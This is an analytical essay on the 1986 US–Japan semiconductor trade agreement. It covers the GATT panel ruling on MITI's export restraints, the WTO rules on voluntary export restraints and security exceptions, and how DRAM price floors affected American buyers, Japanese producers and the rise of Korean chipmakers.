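The letter's vague wording probably made the 1986 agreement possible. The SIA insisted on a number and Japan's producers refused to guarantee one, but both governments could accept a letter that included a number without guaranteeing it. The letter did not specify how to measure the share, what Japan had to do if it fell behind, or who would decide whether it had done enough. The United States decided these questions itself and enforced its decisions with tariffs.

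The 1991 agreement defined the formula each government would use, but Japan's still gave a higher foreign share than the American one, and the two governments continued to dispute what Japan was obliged to do. After Kantor called for emergency talks, a MITI official said the American complaints were convincing his ministry to "never again negotiate a semiconductor-type arrangement". In the 1995 talks on cars and car parts, Japan refused any market-share target, even hours before American tariffs were due to take effect. Kantor published his own estimates of how much more Japan would buy, and Japan had the joint announcement state that its government took no part in calculating them.

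## When a voluntary restraint counts as a government measure

The European Community, which had not signed the agreement, complained under GATT that Japan was restricting its chip exports. Japan replied that its companies had chosen to restrict exports. GATT, the treaty that then governed most world trade, bound only governments, so the case depended on whether a non-binding government request to companies could count as a government measure.

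### Why outsiders objected to the prices

The Community argued that the United States had put its own chip users at a disadvantage by setting price floors, so the two governments were raising prices in other countries too. Prices within Japan stayed lower, which helped Japanese electronics companies compete with everyone else.

The Community also objected to Japan deciding what counted as dumping in Europe. Article VI of GATT lets an importing country put duties on dumped goods if they injure its own industry. The Community said that only the importing country could weigh the benefit of cheap chips to its users against the harm to its producers. MITI did not consider injury when it reviewed export prices, so a country could lose cheap chips even if it had no chip industry to protect.

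Several other governments gave the GATT panel evidence of the effects:

| Complainant | Prices | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 64K DRAM: $0.50–0.65 in July 1986, $0.70–0.90 a year later; 256K DRAM: up 20–50% | Late deliveries, because exporters could not get licences in time |
| Singapore | DRAMs: $1.80 before the agreement, $2.70 or more after it | Up to three months, instead of four to six weeks |
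| Australia | Memory chips: A$4.16 to A$6.20 within a few months | Six to eight weeks for 256K DRAMs; up to six months for some other chips |
| Brazil | 256K memory chips: up 10–25% | Growing uncertainty |

Hong Kong bought about 30% of its integrated circuits from Japan. Singapore imported S$3.8 billion of semiconductors in 1986, 22% of them from Japan. Both used the chips in electronics they exported, so higher chip prices made those exports less competitive. Singapore said its small local assembly firms suffered most, because they had no long-term supply contracts and could not afford large stocks.

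Singapore argued that only Japan's monitoring could explain the price rise, since production costs were falling, but recovering demand and a rising yen could also have raised prices. Hong Kong's prices had also started unusually low. Dataquest put the 64K DRAM at $1.00 in Europe at the end of August 1986, well above what Hong Kong had paid in July. By the following spring the European price was $0.90, the top of Hong Kong's later range. Hong Kong seems to have lost a discount more than it paid a premium. But MITI was trying to stop such cheap sales, so the figures still support the complaint that its measures raised prices.

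The United States pointed to an inconsistency in the European case. The Community complained to GATT that Japan had pushed prices too high, but it had also opened its own dumping investigations into Japanese DRAMs and EPROMs, alleging prices up to 30% below cost. These positions are easier to reconcile if the Community mainly wanted to control the price floor, and it soon set its own.

### Japan's defence

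Japan said that no government measure limited a company's right to export at any price it liked. It said that MITI's requests carried no penalty and that companies avoided dumping because they feared foreign duties and another damaging price war. It added that Japanese society was "not so feudalistic" that companies readily accepted whatever the government asked. Japan also argued that preventing dumping was in the spirit of Article VI and that importing countries had no right to demand dumped goods.

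The Community answered that a request can be completely effective if companies expect that ignoring it will lead to an order. It also warned that exempting informal pressure would favour countries with a tradition of using it, because a government that could telephone a few company presidents would escape the rules that applied to one that had to pass a law.

Japan had recently taken the opposite position in a case about its limits on farm imports. GATT allowed some import limits if a government was also restricting domestic supply, so Japan needed its guidance to farmers to count as a government measure. It told the farm import panel that, as long as such measures worked, it was "irrelevant whether or not the measures were mandatory and statutory". That panel agreed that administrative guidance could qualify, and the chip panel cited its decision.

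### The two-part test

Article XI:1 forbids "prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on exports, whether a government applies them through quotas, export licences or "other measures". The panel noted that some GATT provisions refer to laws or regulations, but this one refers more broadly to measures, and concluded that a measure's legal status did not matter if it restricted exports. An earlier decision had treated a minimum import price as a restriction, and the panel applied the same principle to exports, so Japan could break the rule without setting a quota.

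The panel accepted that governments talk to companies all the time and that not every request is a measure. It required two conditions:

- There had to be reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives or disincentives to comply.
- The restriction had to be essentially dependent on government action or intervention.

A restraint can fail these conditions for opposite reasons. If companies ignore the ministry, they seem to lack sufficient incentives to comply, and if they would have held back anyway, the restraint does not depend on the government. Japan could have used the evasion of late 1986 to argue the first point and the companies' interest in higher prices to argue the second.

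The panel dealt with this by looking at the order of events. Companies had kept selling freely in late 1986, before MITI tightened its controls. The panel reasoned that by April 1987 at the latest, companies knew that their government had made a promise to Washington, that breaking it would hurt Japan, and that MITI could identify whoever broke it. The earlier evasion was therefore evidence that the restraint depended on the government.

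Japan's own statements were especially damaging. Japan told the panel that it only watched prices, but the Community obtained the position paper Japan had given Washington in April 1987 and quoted it to the panel. In that paper, Japan reported the production cutbacks and described actions "aimed at reducing supplies and squeezing out grey market transactions". It also said that the measures had as their "exclusive purpose and effect" the avoidance of below-cost sales in third countries.

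Japan could hardly have avoided this problem, because the United States wanted proof that MITI was controlling the companies, and any evidence that convinced Washington would also help the European Community show that the restraint came from the government.

### What the panel decided

The panel concluded that the requests, price reports, monitoring and production forecasts together formed "a coherent system restricting the sale for export" of chips below cost, in breach of Article XI:1. It found the price data unclear, with only "some evidence" of an increase, but it did not need to prove how much the system had raised prices because GATT practice presumed that a breach harmed the complaining party.

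The licence delays were a separate breach. An earlier GATT decision had accepted import licences issued on the fifth working day as automatic, but MITI had taken up to three months to issue export licences.

Article VI did not excuse Japan, because it allows importing countries to impose duties but does not address action by exporting countries. For the same reason, the panel did not endorse the Community's claim that importing countries had the exclusive right to act against dumping. An exporting country could still try to prevent dumping, as long as it did not restrict exports.

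The Community failed to show a breach on market access. MITI had asked companies to buy foreign chips, not American ones in particular, and sales from other foreign countries had grown faster than American sales. The United States told the panel that an industry's expectations about its market share "certainly were not a commitment by governments". That argument is hard to reconcile with the tariffs the United States was still imposing on Japanese goods because American chip sales in Japan had not grown as expected.

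### Japan's changes and Europe's own price floor

GATT's members adopted the report on 4 May 1988, but Japan and the United States both read it narrowly. According to the GATT minutes, Japan said that neither its requests nor its forecasts by themselves broke the rules. The United States stressed that the panel had faulted Japan's methods and not the agreement. Singapore considered the agreement itself the key problem, and *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But* (Raghavan, 1988) reported that the outcome left open larger questions about the cartelisation of trade.

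Japan gave Washington a broader reading of the GATT ruling. A MITI official told the Los Angeles Times that Japan had informed the Americans it could not continue any of its measures against third-country dumping (*Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*). MITI had never wanted to promise those measures, and the ruling gave it a respectable reason to end them.

It still took Japan more than a year to change the system. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that in March 1989 Japan announced it would collect export prices only after shipment and make its requests "in general terms". Other delegations said they would judge the change by its effect in practice, since Japanese companies tended to treat official advice as an instruction. The new rules took effect on 1 June. Minutes from GATT (1989) record that Japan also agreed to abolish its forecast committee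 and stop interfering with production levels. The Community accepted that this would bring Japan into line with GATT, although nobody compensated chip buyers for the previous two and a half years.

European buyers still faced price floors, because eleven chip makers in Japan agreed in 1989 to minimum prices on DRAMs sold to the Community for five years. Tech Monitor reported that the floors were 8% to 10% above the average cost of production, weighted by each company's output. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 165/90* formally accepted the companies' undertakings in January 1990, and the Council of the European Communities exempted DRAMs covered by them from its antidumping duty. Seven exporters gave similar undertakings on EPROMs in 1991, with reference prices set each quarter, according to CORDIS's *Undertakings of exporters related to Japanese EPROMs*.

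These floors resembled the American ones that had started the dispute, but they had a sounder legal basis than MITI's worldwide monitoring. The Community had conducted its own investigation and was applying its own antidumping law to its own imports. It could also lift the floors when they no longer suited it. It suspended the DRAM floors in 1995 because prices were high, but two years later it planned to bring them back, as CORDIS's *Commission to reintroduce minimum prices for computer chips* (1997) shows.

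### The ban on voluntary export restraints

Under the old GATT, governments often preferred voluntary export restraints to safeguards, the official procedure for emergency protection. A safeguard under Article XIX generally had to apply to imports from every country, and exporting countries could retaliate. A private deal with one exporting country avoided both problems. The Jean Monnet Program (2006) notes that many of these restraints were voluntary "only in a formal sense".

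The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over GATT's rules in 1995. Under Article 11.1(b) of its Agreement on Safeguards, a member may not "seek, take or maintain" voluntary export restraints or similar measures. The word "seek" makes an importing country liable for asking for a restraint, a liability the 1988 panel had not imposed. A footnote's examples of similar measures that afford protection include export-price monitoring systems and discretionary export licensing, which are close to what MITI did. Article 11.3 also forbids governments to encourage or support equivalent restraints by companies.

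Article 11.1(c) limits the ban by exempting measures that a government takes under other parts of GATT or most other WTO agreements on goods. The Anti-Dumping Agreement still lets exporters settle a case by raising their prices, so the Commerce Department's 1986 price floors would have a legal basis today, but MITI's restraint on sales to third countries would not.

The WTO also does not enforce the ban on its own initiative. In 2018 South Korea avoided an American steel tariff by agreeing to limit its steel shipments to the United States to 70% of their recent average. Neither party to such a deal has much reason to complain, so enforcement depends on complaints from outsiders, as it did in the chip case.

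### The security exception

Article XXI of GATT lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade in goods for supplying a military establishment, and a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". Japan did not rely on this exception for its price monitoring. The Community challenged the delays that price checks had added to the CoCom controls, but not the controls themselves.

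The United States has long argued that each government alone can decide whether the security exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel held that it could judge for itself whether an emergency existed, and that an emergency could include "heightened tension or crisis". A government could largely define its own security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to be plausibly related to those interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency.

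In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium. They found that the international situation it described, which included worldwide excess capacity, was not serious enough to be an emergency. But the panel in China's case held that the Agreement on Safeguards did not apply, because the United States had acted under Article XXI. On that reasoning, a government that sincerely invokes security can escape that agreement's ban on voluntary restraints even if its defence later fails, though it must still comply with the rest of GATT. The United States appealed to an Appellate Body that had no members, which left the rulings without legal force.

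### Whether a limit on production is an export restriction

Article XI:1 covers restrictions on "the exportation or sale for export" of a product and does not mention production. In 1988 the Community argued that this made no difference if a government cut production to reduce exports. The panel found that MITI's forecasts had helped reduce production and so strengthened the other measures, but it did not decide whether a production limit alone would break the rule. Japan's later promise not to interfere with production was part of a settlement and set no precedent on this point.

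Other parts of GATT suggest that a production limit alone is lawful. Article XI:2(c) permits some import restrictions on farm and fish products when a government is also limiting domestic production, and Article XX(g) can excuse export restrictions that conserve natural resources if similar limits apply at home. Both provisions would be odd if limiting production were itself a breach. When the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's restrictions on rare earths in 2012, they contested its export quotas and duties but not its production quotas. No panel has ruled on the oil production quotas of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC).

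A production cap could still be challenged, because WTO rulings have read "restriction" broadly, to include measures whose design limits exports. In a country that exports nearly all its chips, a cap would reduce exports almost one for one. Even so, a cap that treated domestic and foreign buyers alike would probably be lawful. A cap would be much more vulnerable to challenge if officials reserved chips for domestic customers or enforced it through export licences.

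A government negotiating a limit on chip output could not avoid these rules simply by asking its companies to cooperate. The WTO panel in *Argentina – Hides and Leather* (2000) held that Article XI does not require governments to prevent private cartels from restricting exports. But a restraint that companies adopted because their government had promised it to another government could well meet the 1988 test. If the limit restricted exports, the exporting country would probably need the security exception in Article XXI, which refers to a government's own essential security interests. An ally would therefore have to explain how the limit protected its own security, and citing pressure from Washington would not be enough.

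## Who paid and who profited

When exporters hold back chips, customers compete for the rest and the price rises. The exporters earn a scarcity profit, which economists call a quota rent. It equals the gap between the price customers pay and the price exporters would otherwise have accepted, multiplied by the number of chips sold. A tariff can raise the price by the same amount, but the importing government collects the money.

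In the earlier example of ten identical chip companies, a 10% cut in output raises the price from $2.00 to about $2.47. Customers pay an extra $4.2 million for the nine million chips they still buy, which is the quota rent. The companies' profits rise by only $2.7 million because they give up $1.50 on each of the million chips they no longer sell. Customers lose about $4.4 million in total because they also go without a million chips that were worth more to them than $2.00. If the customers are in one country and the producers in another, the importing country bears the whole loss.

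### How far prices rose

The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, according to Irwin, an increase of 59%. Memory chips normally get cheaper. In a defence of the agreement, published by Tech Monitor in 1988, the SIA said customers expected prices to fall by 25% a year. At that rate, the chip would have cost about $1.24 at the end of 1988.

Flamm (1993), in *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, checked the usual market-research figures against a sample of purchase contracts. His price index for American buyers of 256K DRAMs rose 18% in the year to the first quarter of 1988 and 40% the following year. The price of the newer 1M chip rose about 41% in a single quarter at the start of 1988. Flamm writes that these were the first substantial and sustained increases in the chip industry's recorded history.

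Large computer makers bought under contract, and one industry source told Flamm that such contracts covered about 70% of DRAM sales in early 1989. The rest went through distributors and the grey market, where prices could rise much further. Physics Today's *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry* (1990) gives the price of a 1M DRAM as $40 in June 1988 and $14 a year later. Flamm's contract index for the same chip hardly moved between spring 1988 and early 1989, so $40 was probably what buyers without contracts paid.

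This difference matters for Flamm's estimate, in Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*, that higher chip prices added over $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer. A computer with 640 kilobytes of memory needed twenty 256K DRAMs. At Irwin's prices, the twenty chips together cost $26 more at the end of 1988 than two years earlier, or $45 more than if the price had fallen by 25% a year. The $100 figure is plausible only for a machine with much more memory or a manufacturer that had to buy on the open market.

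Japanese computer makers seem to have suffered less. Irwin notes that long-term supply prices in Japan were largely unchanged, so American computer makers paid more for chips that their Japanese rivals could still buy at the old price.

### Why prices rose

Irwin attributes the increase mainly to a surge in demand from computer makers. He also blames the production cuts that MITI had requested, which by 1988 had affected investment in new plants. A boom in demand can raise memory prices by itself. According to ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026), prices for random-access memory rose 90% in the first quarter of 2026, when no comparable agreement was in force.

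The SIA argued in Tech Monitor that ending the agreement would not add a single chip to the supply. It said that the plants producing 1M DRAMs dated from 1985–86, when chip makers were losing money, and that similar shortages had occurred in 1975, 1980 and 1984. The table totals the investment figures Parsons collected for NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu, which allow a check on this argument.

| Year | Investment in chip plants (¥ billion) | Chip production (¥ billion) | Investment as a share of production |
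|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 549 | 1,825 | 30% |
| 1985 | 334 | 1,430 | 23% |
| 1986 | 160 | 1,456 | 11% |
| 1987 | 190 | 1,637 | 12% |
| 1988 | 315 | 2,082 | 15% |
| 1989 | 383 | 2,293 | 17% |

The SIA was largely right about the timing. Investment fell 71% between 1984 and 1986, and more than half of the drop came in 1985, before the agreement. The industry would have been short of capacity in 1988 even without the agreement.

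The agreement could still have delayed the recovery. In 1987 production rose by 12% in value, but the share of it that the four companies invested hardly rose. Flamm argues that MITI's pressure held them back. Parsons finds that Toshiba, the largest DRAM maker, fits this account because its investment stayed flat relative to production for several years. NEC and Fujitsu fit it less well, since both were investing much more by 1988. The figures cover every kind of chip, and memory made up only about 30% of Japanese chip production, so a cut in DRAM investment alone might not show up in them.

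In theory, the agreement could also have encouraged investment, because a price floor limits how much a company can lose on a new plant. Parsons thinks a lack of DRAM capacity probably raised prices, but he cannot tell whether the agreement or poor planning caused that lack. In his price study, Flamm says only that it is "reasonable to suspect" that the agreement helped to reverse the long fall in prices. The agreement probably made an existing shortage worse, but nobody has shown by how much.

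### Why EPROM prices did not follow

EPROMs had price floors too, and their price in Europe rose sharply in the spring of 1987, but Irwin finds no EPROM price bubble like the one in DRAMs. He attributes this to Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor, which had never stopped making EPROMs, so Japanese companies had a much smaller share of the market and less power over the price. If Japanese companies held back supply, customers could buy from American ones.

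DRAM buyers had few alternatives to Japanese suppliers. Flamm puts the Japanese share of world DRAM sales in this period at 80% to 90%, so MITI's minimum export prices acted as a floor for the whole world market.

The comparison suggests that the price floors alone did not cause the 1988 jump, and that restraint raises prices much more when the restrained companies control most of the supply. But it involves only two products, and demand for them may have grown at different rates. A computer maker adding memory to its machines needed many more DRAMs but not necessarily more EPROMs.

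### Whether the companies learned to collude

MITI became less active in the DRAM market from 1989, yet Irwin reports that American prices remained substantially above estimates of the FMVs. Since prices were well above this floor, something else was keeping DRAMs expensive. The FMVs covered full cost plus a profit of 8%, so the companies must also have been earning unusually high margins.

Japanese chipmakers may have learned to limit competition among themselves. The economist Kala Krishna uses the term "facilitating practice" for a trade restriction that makes it easier for rivals to avoid competing, even without an explicit agreement. MITI's forecasts and price reports had helped the chipmakers do this, and they had found out how profitable it could be. They could draw on that experience after the ministry stepped back.

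According to the review in Issues in Science and Technology, Flamm concludes that a cartel formed under MITI's guidance and later became "a purely private affair". Irwin quotes him as saying that before 1986 Japanese producers seem to have coordinated restraint successfully only after officials responded to trade friction. If so, the companies needed a government to organise them, and the agreement gave MITI a reason to do it.

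High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a shortage also raises prices. When every plant is running at capacity, even fierce competitors can charge far more than their costs until someone builds another. Better evidence would be that companies left plants idle or agreed to postpone new ones while prices were high.

Flamm also relies on wide differences in spot prices between North America, Europe and Asia. But MITI itself could have caused these differences, since Flamm says the ministry had informal guidelines for dividing supplies between export regions. In his contract data, European buyers paid only slightly more than American ones in 1988.

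American customers complained that Japanese suppliers would not sell them enough chips and hinted that this was revenge for the trade dispute. Irwin thinks the suppliers more likely served their long-standing customers first. Either way, rationing fits poorly with a profit-maximizing cartel, which would have raised prices until demand matched supply. The companies also did not prevent a glut. By January 1990, there were too many memory chips worldwide and prices were falling, according to Time's *No Thanks, No Memories* (1990).

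There is strong evidence, including statements by Toshiba and Hitachi, that companies restrained output together under MITI. They plausibly continued to do so privately after 1989, but the price data cannot show whether they did.

### Estimates of the gains and losses

Japanese producers made about $1.2 billion in profit on 1M DRAMs in 1988, according to market analysts whom Irwin cites through an earlier paper by Flamm. This figure could overstate what the agreement was worth to them, because they would have earned part of the profit in any boom, or understate it, because it leaves out the 256K chip. They had lost an estimated $4 billion in the slump.

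Hufbauer and Elliott, in *Measuring the Costs of Protection in the United States*, try to isolate the effect of the restriction. Studies of this kind estimate what the price would have been without protection and then calculate how much each group gained or lost from the difference. For the semiconductor agreement, Irwin reports these results:

| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| American chip producers | $260 million gain |
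| Foreign chip producers | $835 million gain |
| American chip buyers | $1.2 billion loss |

The United States as a whole therefore lost about $940 million, and foreign producers received nearly 90% of that. Hufbauer and Elliott estimate that the foreign share of the net loss from all American trade protection in 1990 was perhaps 70%. The chip agreement gave foreign companies an unusually large share, as one would expect when a government restricts imports without collecting a duty.

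They also estimate that the agreement increased American chip employment by about 2,300 jobs, at a cost to chip buyers of over $500,000 per job. Irwin calls the figures "back-of-the-envelope", and they depend on how much of the price increase the agreement caused. If the boom in demand caused most of the increase, the gains and losses were all smaller. The split between the groups is more reliable than the totals, because it mostly reflects who was selling the chips.

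In another rough calculation, the economist Arthur Denzau (1988) estimated that computer makers lost one job for every DRAM job the agreement saved. By that estimate, even if the agreement had saved all of the roughly 13,000 DRAM-related jobs at Texas Instruments and Micron, the net effect on employment would have been close to zero.

### What American chip makers gained

Texas Instruments and Micron did very well. DRAMs accounted for as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, according to figures Irwin takes from Laura Tyson. Texas Instruments' chief executive, Jerry Junkins, told the Senate Finance Committee in 1991 that the company had invested over $1 billion in DRAM plants and research in five years.

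Junkins also argued that chip buyers benefit from having several suppliers. He said a customer may enjoy very low prices for a while but will eventually lose if one dominant supplier is left. The 1988 shortage supports his argument. American computer makers suffered partly because so few companies outside Japan made DRAMs. If Micron and Texas Instruments would have quit making DRAMs without the agreement, keeping them in the market was a benefit that the welfare estimates may miss. But it is hard to know whether they would have, since both had stayed through the worst of the slump.

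Investors expected American chip makers to gain. According to Irwin, an early version of an event study by John Hughes, Stefanie Lenway and Judy Rayburn found that American merchant producers' share prices rose by more than the overall market would predict on several important dates in 1986 and 1987. The published version, *Stock Price Effects of U.S. Trade Policy Responses to Japanese Trading Practices* (1997), covers events from the SIA's petition to the 1986 agreement and finds that chip buyers appeared to benefit as well.

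That result is compatible with the $1.2 billion loss because the two measure different things. Share prices in 1986 reflected what investors expected, and few people then foresaw the shortage of 1988. Investors may also have hoped that pressure on Japan would help American computer makers sell more there. The study is good evidence that the agreement looked valuable at the time, but it offers little evidence of who eventually paid for it.

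High prices did not bring other American companies back into DRAMs. The most serious attempt to return was U.S. Memories, a joint venture that Sanford Kane left IBM to lead in June 1989. Physics Today describes a plan for four plants making 4M DRAMs from a design licensed from IBM, with the first chips due in 1991. IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor and LSI Logic backed the venture. Members were to invest $500 million, and the venture was to borrow another $500 million.

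Each member also had to buy some of the output. For example, a company that owned 5% of the venture had to take 2.5% of its chips. Apple and Sun Microsystems refused to join. Herbert Fusfeld, a technology policy specialist, told Physics Today that members would have been tied to a supplier whose chips might be neither the best nor the cheapest. Kane lowered the target to $300 million, but Tech Monitor reported that even this was too much to raise, and he gave up in January 1990. A week later, Intel announced that it would sell DRAMs made by a Japanese company under its own name.

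The fall in prices during 1989 had removed much of the reason to invest. Chip buyers wanted another supplier when DRAMs were scarce, but a new plant would take about two years to start production, and by then they might be able to buy more cheaply elsewhere. The agreement raised prices for only a year or two, so it could not remove that risk.

Irwin thinks that American companies were right to stay out of the memory market. Its growth slowed from almost 15% a year in 1984–88 to about 7% in 1988–92, while sales of microprocessors and similar chips grew by over 20% a year and earned higher profits. Existing DRAM makers and new producers in South Korea therefore profited most from higher DRAM prices.

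### How computer makers got rid of the price floors

Chip buyers had complained since the first FMVs appeared in August 1986, but no organisation represented them alone. The American Electronics Association's members included chip makers, and another large trade association had Japanese members. In July 1988 Tandem told the American Electronics Association's board that there was an "urgent need" to change the agreement, but the board essentially ignored Tandem's appeal.

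In early 1989 the chief executives of IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard founded the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP) as a counterpart to the SIA, to which IBM also belonged. They invited other computer makers to join for $50,000 each and told them the semiconductor agreement would be the group's first project.

The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted the new Bush administration to name Japan as a priority country for trade action because foreign companies were still far from a 20% share of the Japanese market. The Computer Systems Policy Project called this "unnecessary and unwise" and said the agreement should not be extended. Trade Representative Carla Hills, who had criticised the 20% figure as managed trade, could no longer simply follow the chip industry. Her office told the two groups to settle their differences themselves.

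In October 1990, the SIA and the CSPP jointly proposed that the Commerce Department stop collecting cost and price data and setting FMVs, but that the 20% target stay. The bargain was fairly easy to reach because the CSPP was largely indifferent to the target as long as sanctions did not hurt its members, and the price floors the SIA gave up had not been binding for years. Computer makers still had good reason to want them gone, because the floors could have mattered again if the glut had continued.

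Rod Canion, the head of Compaq, spoke for the CSPP at the Senate Finance Committee hearing in March 1991. He said that computer makers had been unable to get the parts they needed to fill orders, though he did not blame the agreement entirely. His main objection was that once governments and companies start managing prices together, they almost inevitably affect supply too. The two industries instead proposed a three-month "fast track" for dumping complaints, so the government could act against a company that sold too cheaply, without having to set everyone's prices in advance.

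The new agreement in June 1991 dropped the price floors. In a comment published with Irwin's study, the economist Andrew Dick takes this as evidence that the chip industry was less powerful than it appeared, because it could not keep the protection it had won. American chip makers could still file ordinary dumping cases, and Micron filed one against South Korean DRAM producers in April 1992.

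## What Korean producers gained

When some producers hold back output, the price rises for all of them, including those that never agreed to hold back. The outsiders can sell at the higher price, use the profits to expand, and so replace part of the output that the members of the agreement gave up. This is called leakage, and its rate is the share of the cut that outsiders replace:

leakage rate = increase in outsiders' output ÷ cut in members' output

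At 100%, the price is back where it started and the members have given up sales for nothing.

Much less leakage than that can spoil an agreement. In the earlier example, ten identical companies each make a million chips a quarter, sell them for $2.00 each, and spend $0.50 per chip on materials and labour. Suppose nine agree to cut output by 10%, while the tenth is a foreign company outside the agreement. The table gives quarterly earnings after running costs.

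| Situation | Price | Each member earns | The outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts output | $2.00 | $1.50 million | $1.50 million |
| The members cut; the outsider makes as many chips as before | $2.42 | $1.72 million | $1.92 million |
| The members cut; the outsider makes 450,000 more chips (50% leakage) | $2.19 | $1.52 million | $2.45 million |

At 50% leakage, the members lose nearly all their gain, because they still make the whole cut but keep less than half of the price increase. The outsider's extra $420,000 a quarter helps it pay for the plant it needs to expand. Its advantage can also outlast the agreement, because the additional production moves it down the learning curve.

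The 1986 agreement did not bind Korean chip makers, but they were too small to replace much Japanese output at first. Japan had nearly 80% of world DRAM sales in 1987 and Korea had 3%, according to Dataquest figures in the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*. If Japanese companies had cut output by a tenth, Korean companies would have needed to grow to almost four times their size to replace it. Added Korean output therefore did little to hold down prices in 1988. Korean companies earned higher profits first and gained a large market share only later.

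### From heavy losses to the shortage of 1988

Korea's three memory makers, Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (later LG), each belonged to a chaebol, one of the big conglomerates that dominate Korean business. In February 1983, more than three years before the agreement, Samsung's head, Lee Byung Chul, decided to invest heavily in memory chips. *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry* (Kim, 1996) describes what followed, using company histories and interviews.

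Samsung entered the market with a 64K DRAM in September 1984, just as prices were collapsing. Kim says the chip's price fell from about $3 to $0.30 by the middle of 1985, a steeper drop than the one Irwin reports. Samsung's capital spending in 1984 and 1985 was three times its chip sales, and profits from the group's telecommunications and consumer electronics businesses covered the difference. By the end of 1986, its chip business had lost about 200 billion won, or $250 million.

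Hyundai had never made electronics before. It began with static memory chips, partly to avoid competing with Japanese DRAM makers, but static chips were harder to make and too many were defective. It switched to DRAMs in 1985, using designs from a small American company, Vitelic. With Vitelic's 256K design, fewer than 30% of the chips worked. In 1986 Hyundai's chip sales were a tenth of its investment.

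The first American price floors, which applied only to Japanese companies, brought Korean producers some business. Okuyama (2013), in *半導体の歴史* (*History of Semiconductors*), writes that buyers' orders went mainly to NEC, whose floor was low, and to Korean makers, which had none. But Korean companies were still losing money, and on 15 April 1987 the General Accounting Office called the agreement's effect on "nascent" chip production in developing countries, "principally Korea", uncertain. This judgement was reasonable at the time, because demand was weak and industry representatives had told the office that DRAM and EPROM prices gave new firms no incentive to enter the market.

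Prices recovered later that year. Kim attributes the shortage of 256K DRAMs to Japanese production cuts and rising demand from American computer makers, and calls it a "window of opportunity" for Korean firms. Samsung erased its accumulated losses and, according to a study that Kim cites, recovered five years of investment in one year. Okuyama puts Samsung's net profit at 320 billion won in one year of the boom. That figure comes from a trade-journal history and is less well documented than Kim's, but a profit of that size would have covered the earlier losses.

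Hyundai made its first profit in 1988, largely on 256K DRAMs, some of which it produced under contract for Texas Instruments. About 70% of the chips Korea made that year were exported under such contracts, and buyers such as IBM and Intel sold or used them as their own.

Goldstar is the clearest example of high profits attracting a new producer. It had concentrated on other chips and decided to enter the DRAM market only in 1989, after seeing Samsung's success. Hitachi, a Japanese company subject to the price floors, supplied the technology and so helped create a competitor that was free of them.

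### How quickly Korea's share grew

The 1996 figure in this table comes from Mushkudiani (2000), in *The Korean Semiconductor Industry*, a master's thesis.

| Year | Samsung's share of world memory sales | Korea's share of the DRAM market | Japan's share of the DRAM market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | virtually zero | | | Kim |
| 1986 | 1.4% | | | Kim |
| 1987 | | 3% | nearly 80% | Los Angeles Times |
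| 1988 | 5.6% | | | Kim |
| 1991 | | nearly 19% | 57% | Los Angeles Times |
| 1993 | 10.2% | | | Kim |
| 1996 | | about 40% | about 40% | Mushkudiani |

Samsung's share covers all memory chips, so it is not directly comparable with the DRAM figures. The 40% figure for 1996 is the least certain and may be a little high. Kim cites a 1995 newspaper forecast that Korea would not reach 39% until 1998. According to Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, Korea overtook Japan in memory chips in 1999.

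Samsung's share of the DRAM market quadrupled between 1986 and 1988, which is consistent with the shortage having given it a large boost. But Korean producers as a group gained more market share in the five years after the price floors ended in 1991 than in the four years before. The agreement can explain that later growth only indirectly, through the plants and experience that earlier profits had paid for.

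Korea's share of US semiconductor imports also rose, from about 8% in 1988 to 15% in 1989, according to Bown. But the United States changed its tariff classification between those two years, so some of the increase may come from how officials counted chips.

### Other reasons for Korea's rise

Korean companies bought much of their early technology abroad. Samsung licensed its 64K and 256K DRAM technology from Micron, which later brought a dumping case against it. The Los Angeles Times reports that Samsung was still paying 12.5% of its chip sales in royalties in 1989. These licences allowed Samsung to enter the market so quickly, but a design alone did not make a company competitive, as Hyundai found with Vitelic's design.

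Shin places more weight on mass production, by which he means aggressive investment, rapid increases in output and constant improvements in manufacturing. He thinks this explains Japan's success in the early 1980s, Korea's in the early 1990s and Japan's later decline. In steel, he argues, established companies could get stuck with old plants while latecomers built modern ones. All chip makers have to re-equip every three or four years for a new generation of chips, so a latecomer has no such advantage and must catch up by investing and learning faster.

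Samsung kept adding capacity through the slump of 1985 and 1986, while the big Japanese companies were cutting their investment by more than two-thirds. Without those plants, it would have had few chips to sell in 1988. High prices alone were not enough to gain market share. European companies were not subject to the American price floors either, but they had only 2.4% of the DRAM market in the mid-1990s, according to Kim's figures.

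But the investment and leakage explanations partly overlap. Samsung's conglomerate could pay for the first plants with profits from its other businesses, but Kim cites a study which found that the company's finances had become very risky before the boom. The profits of 1988 then helped pay for the next generation of chips. Samsung had begun mass-producing 4M DRAMs by the end of 1989, only about six months behind the leaders.

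The yen's rise also helped Korean exporters. Okuyama gives an exchange rate of ¥168 to the dollar in 1986 and ¥94 in 1995. At those rates, a chip that cost ¥336 to make would have cost $2.00 in 1986 and $3.57 in 1995. Japanese companies had to cut their yen costs by 44% to keep their dollar costs the same. This gave Korean companies an advantage regardless of the trade agreement. The advantage was smaller than the exchange rate suggests because Korean chip makers bought about half of their production equipment from Japan and had to pay more dollars for it as the yen rose.

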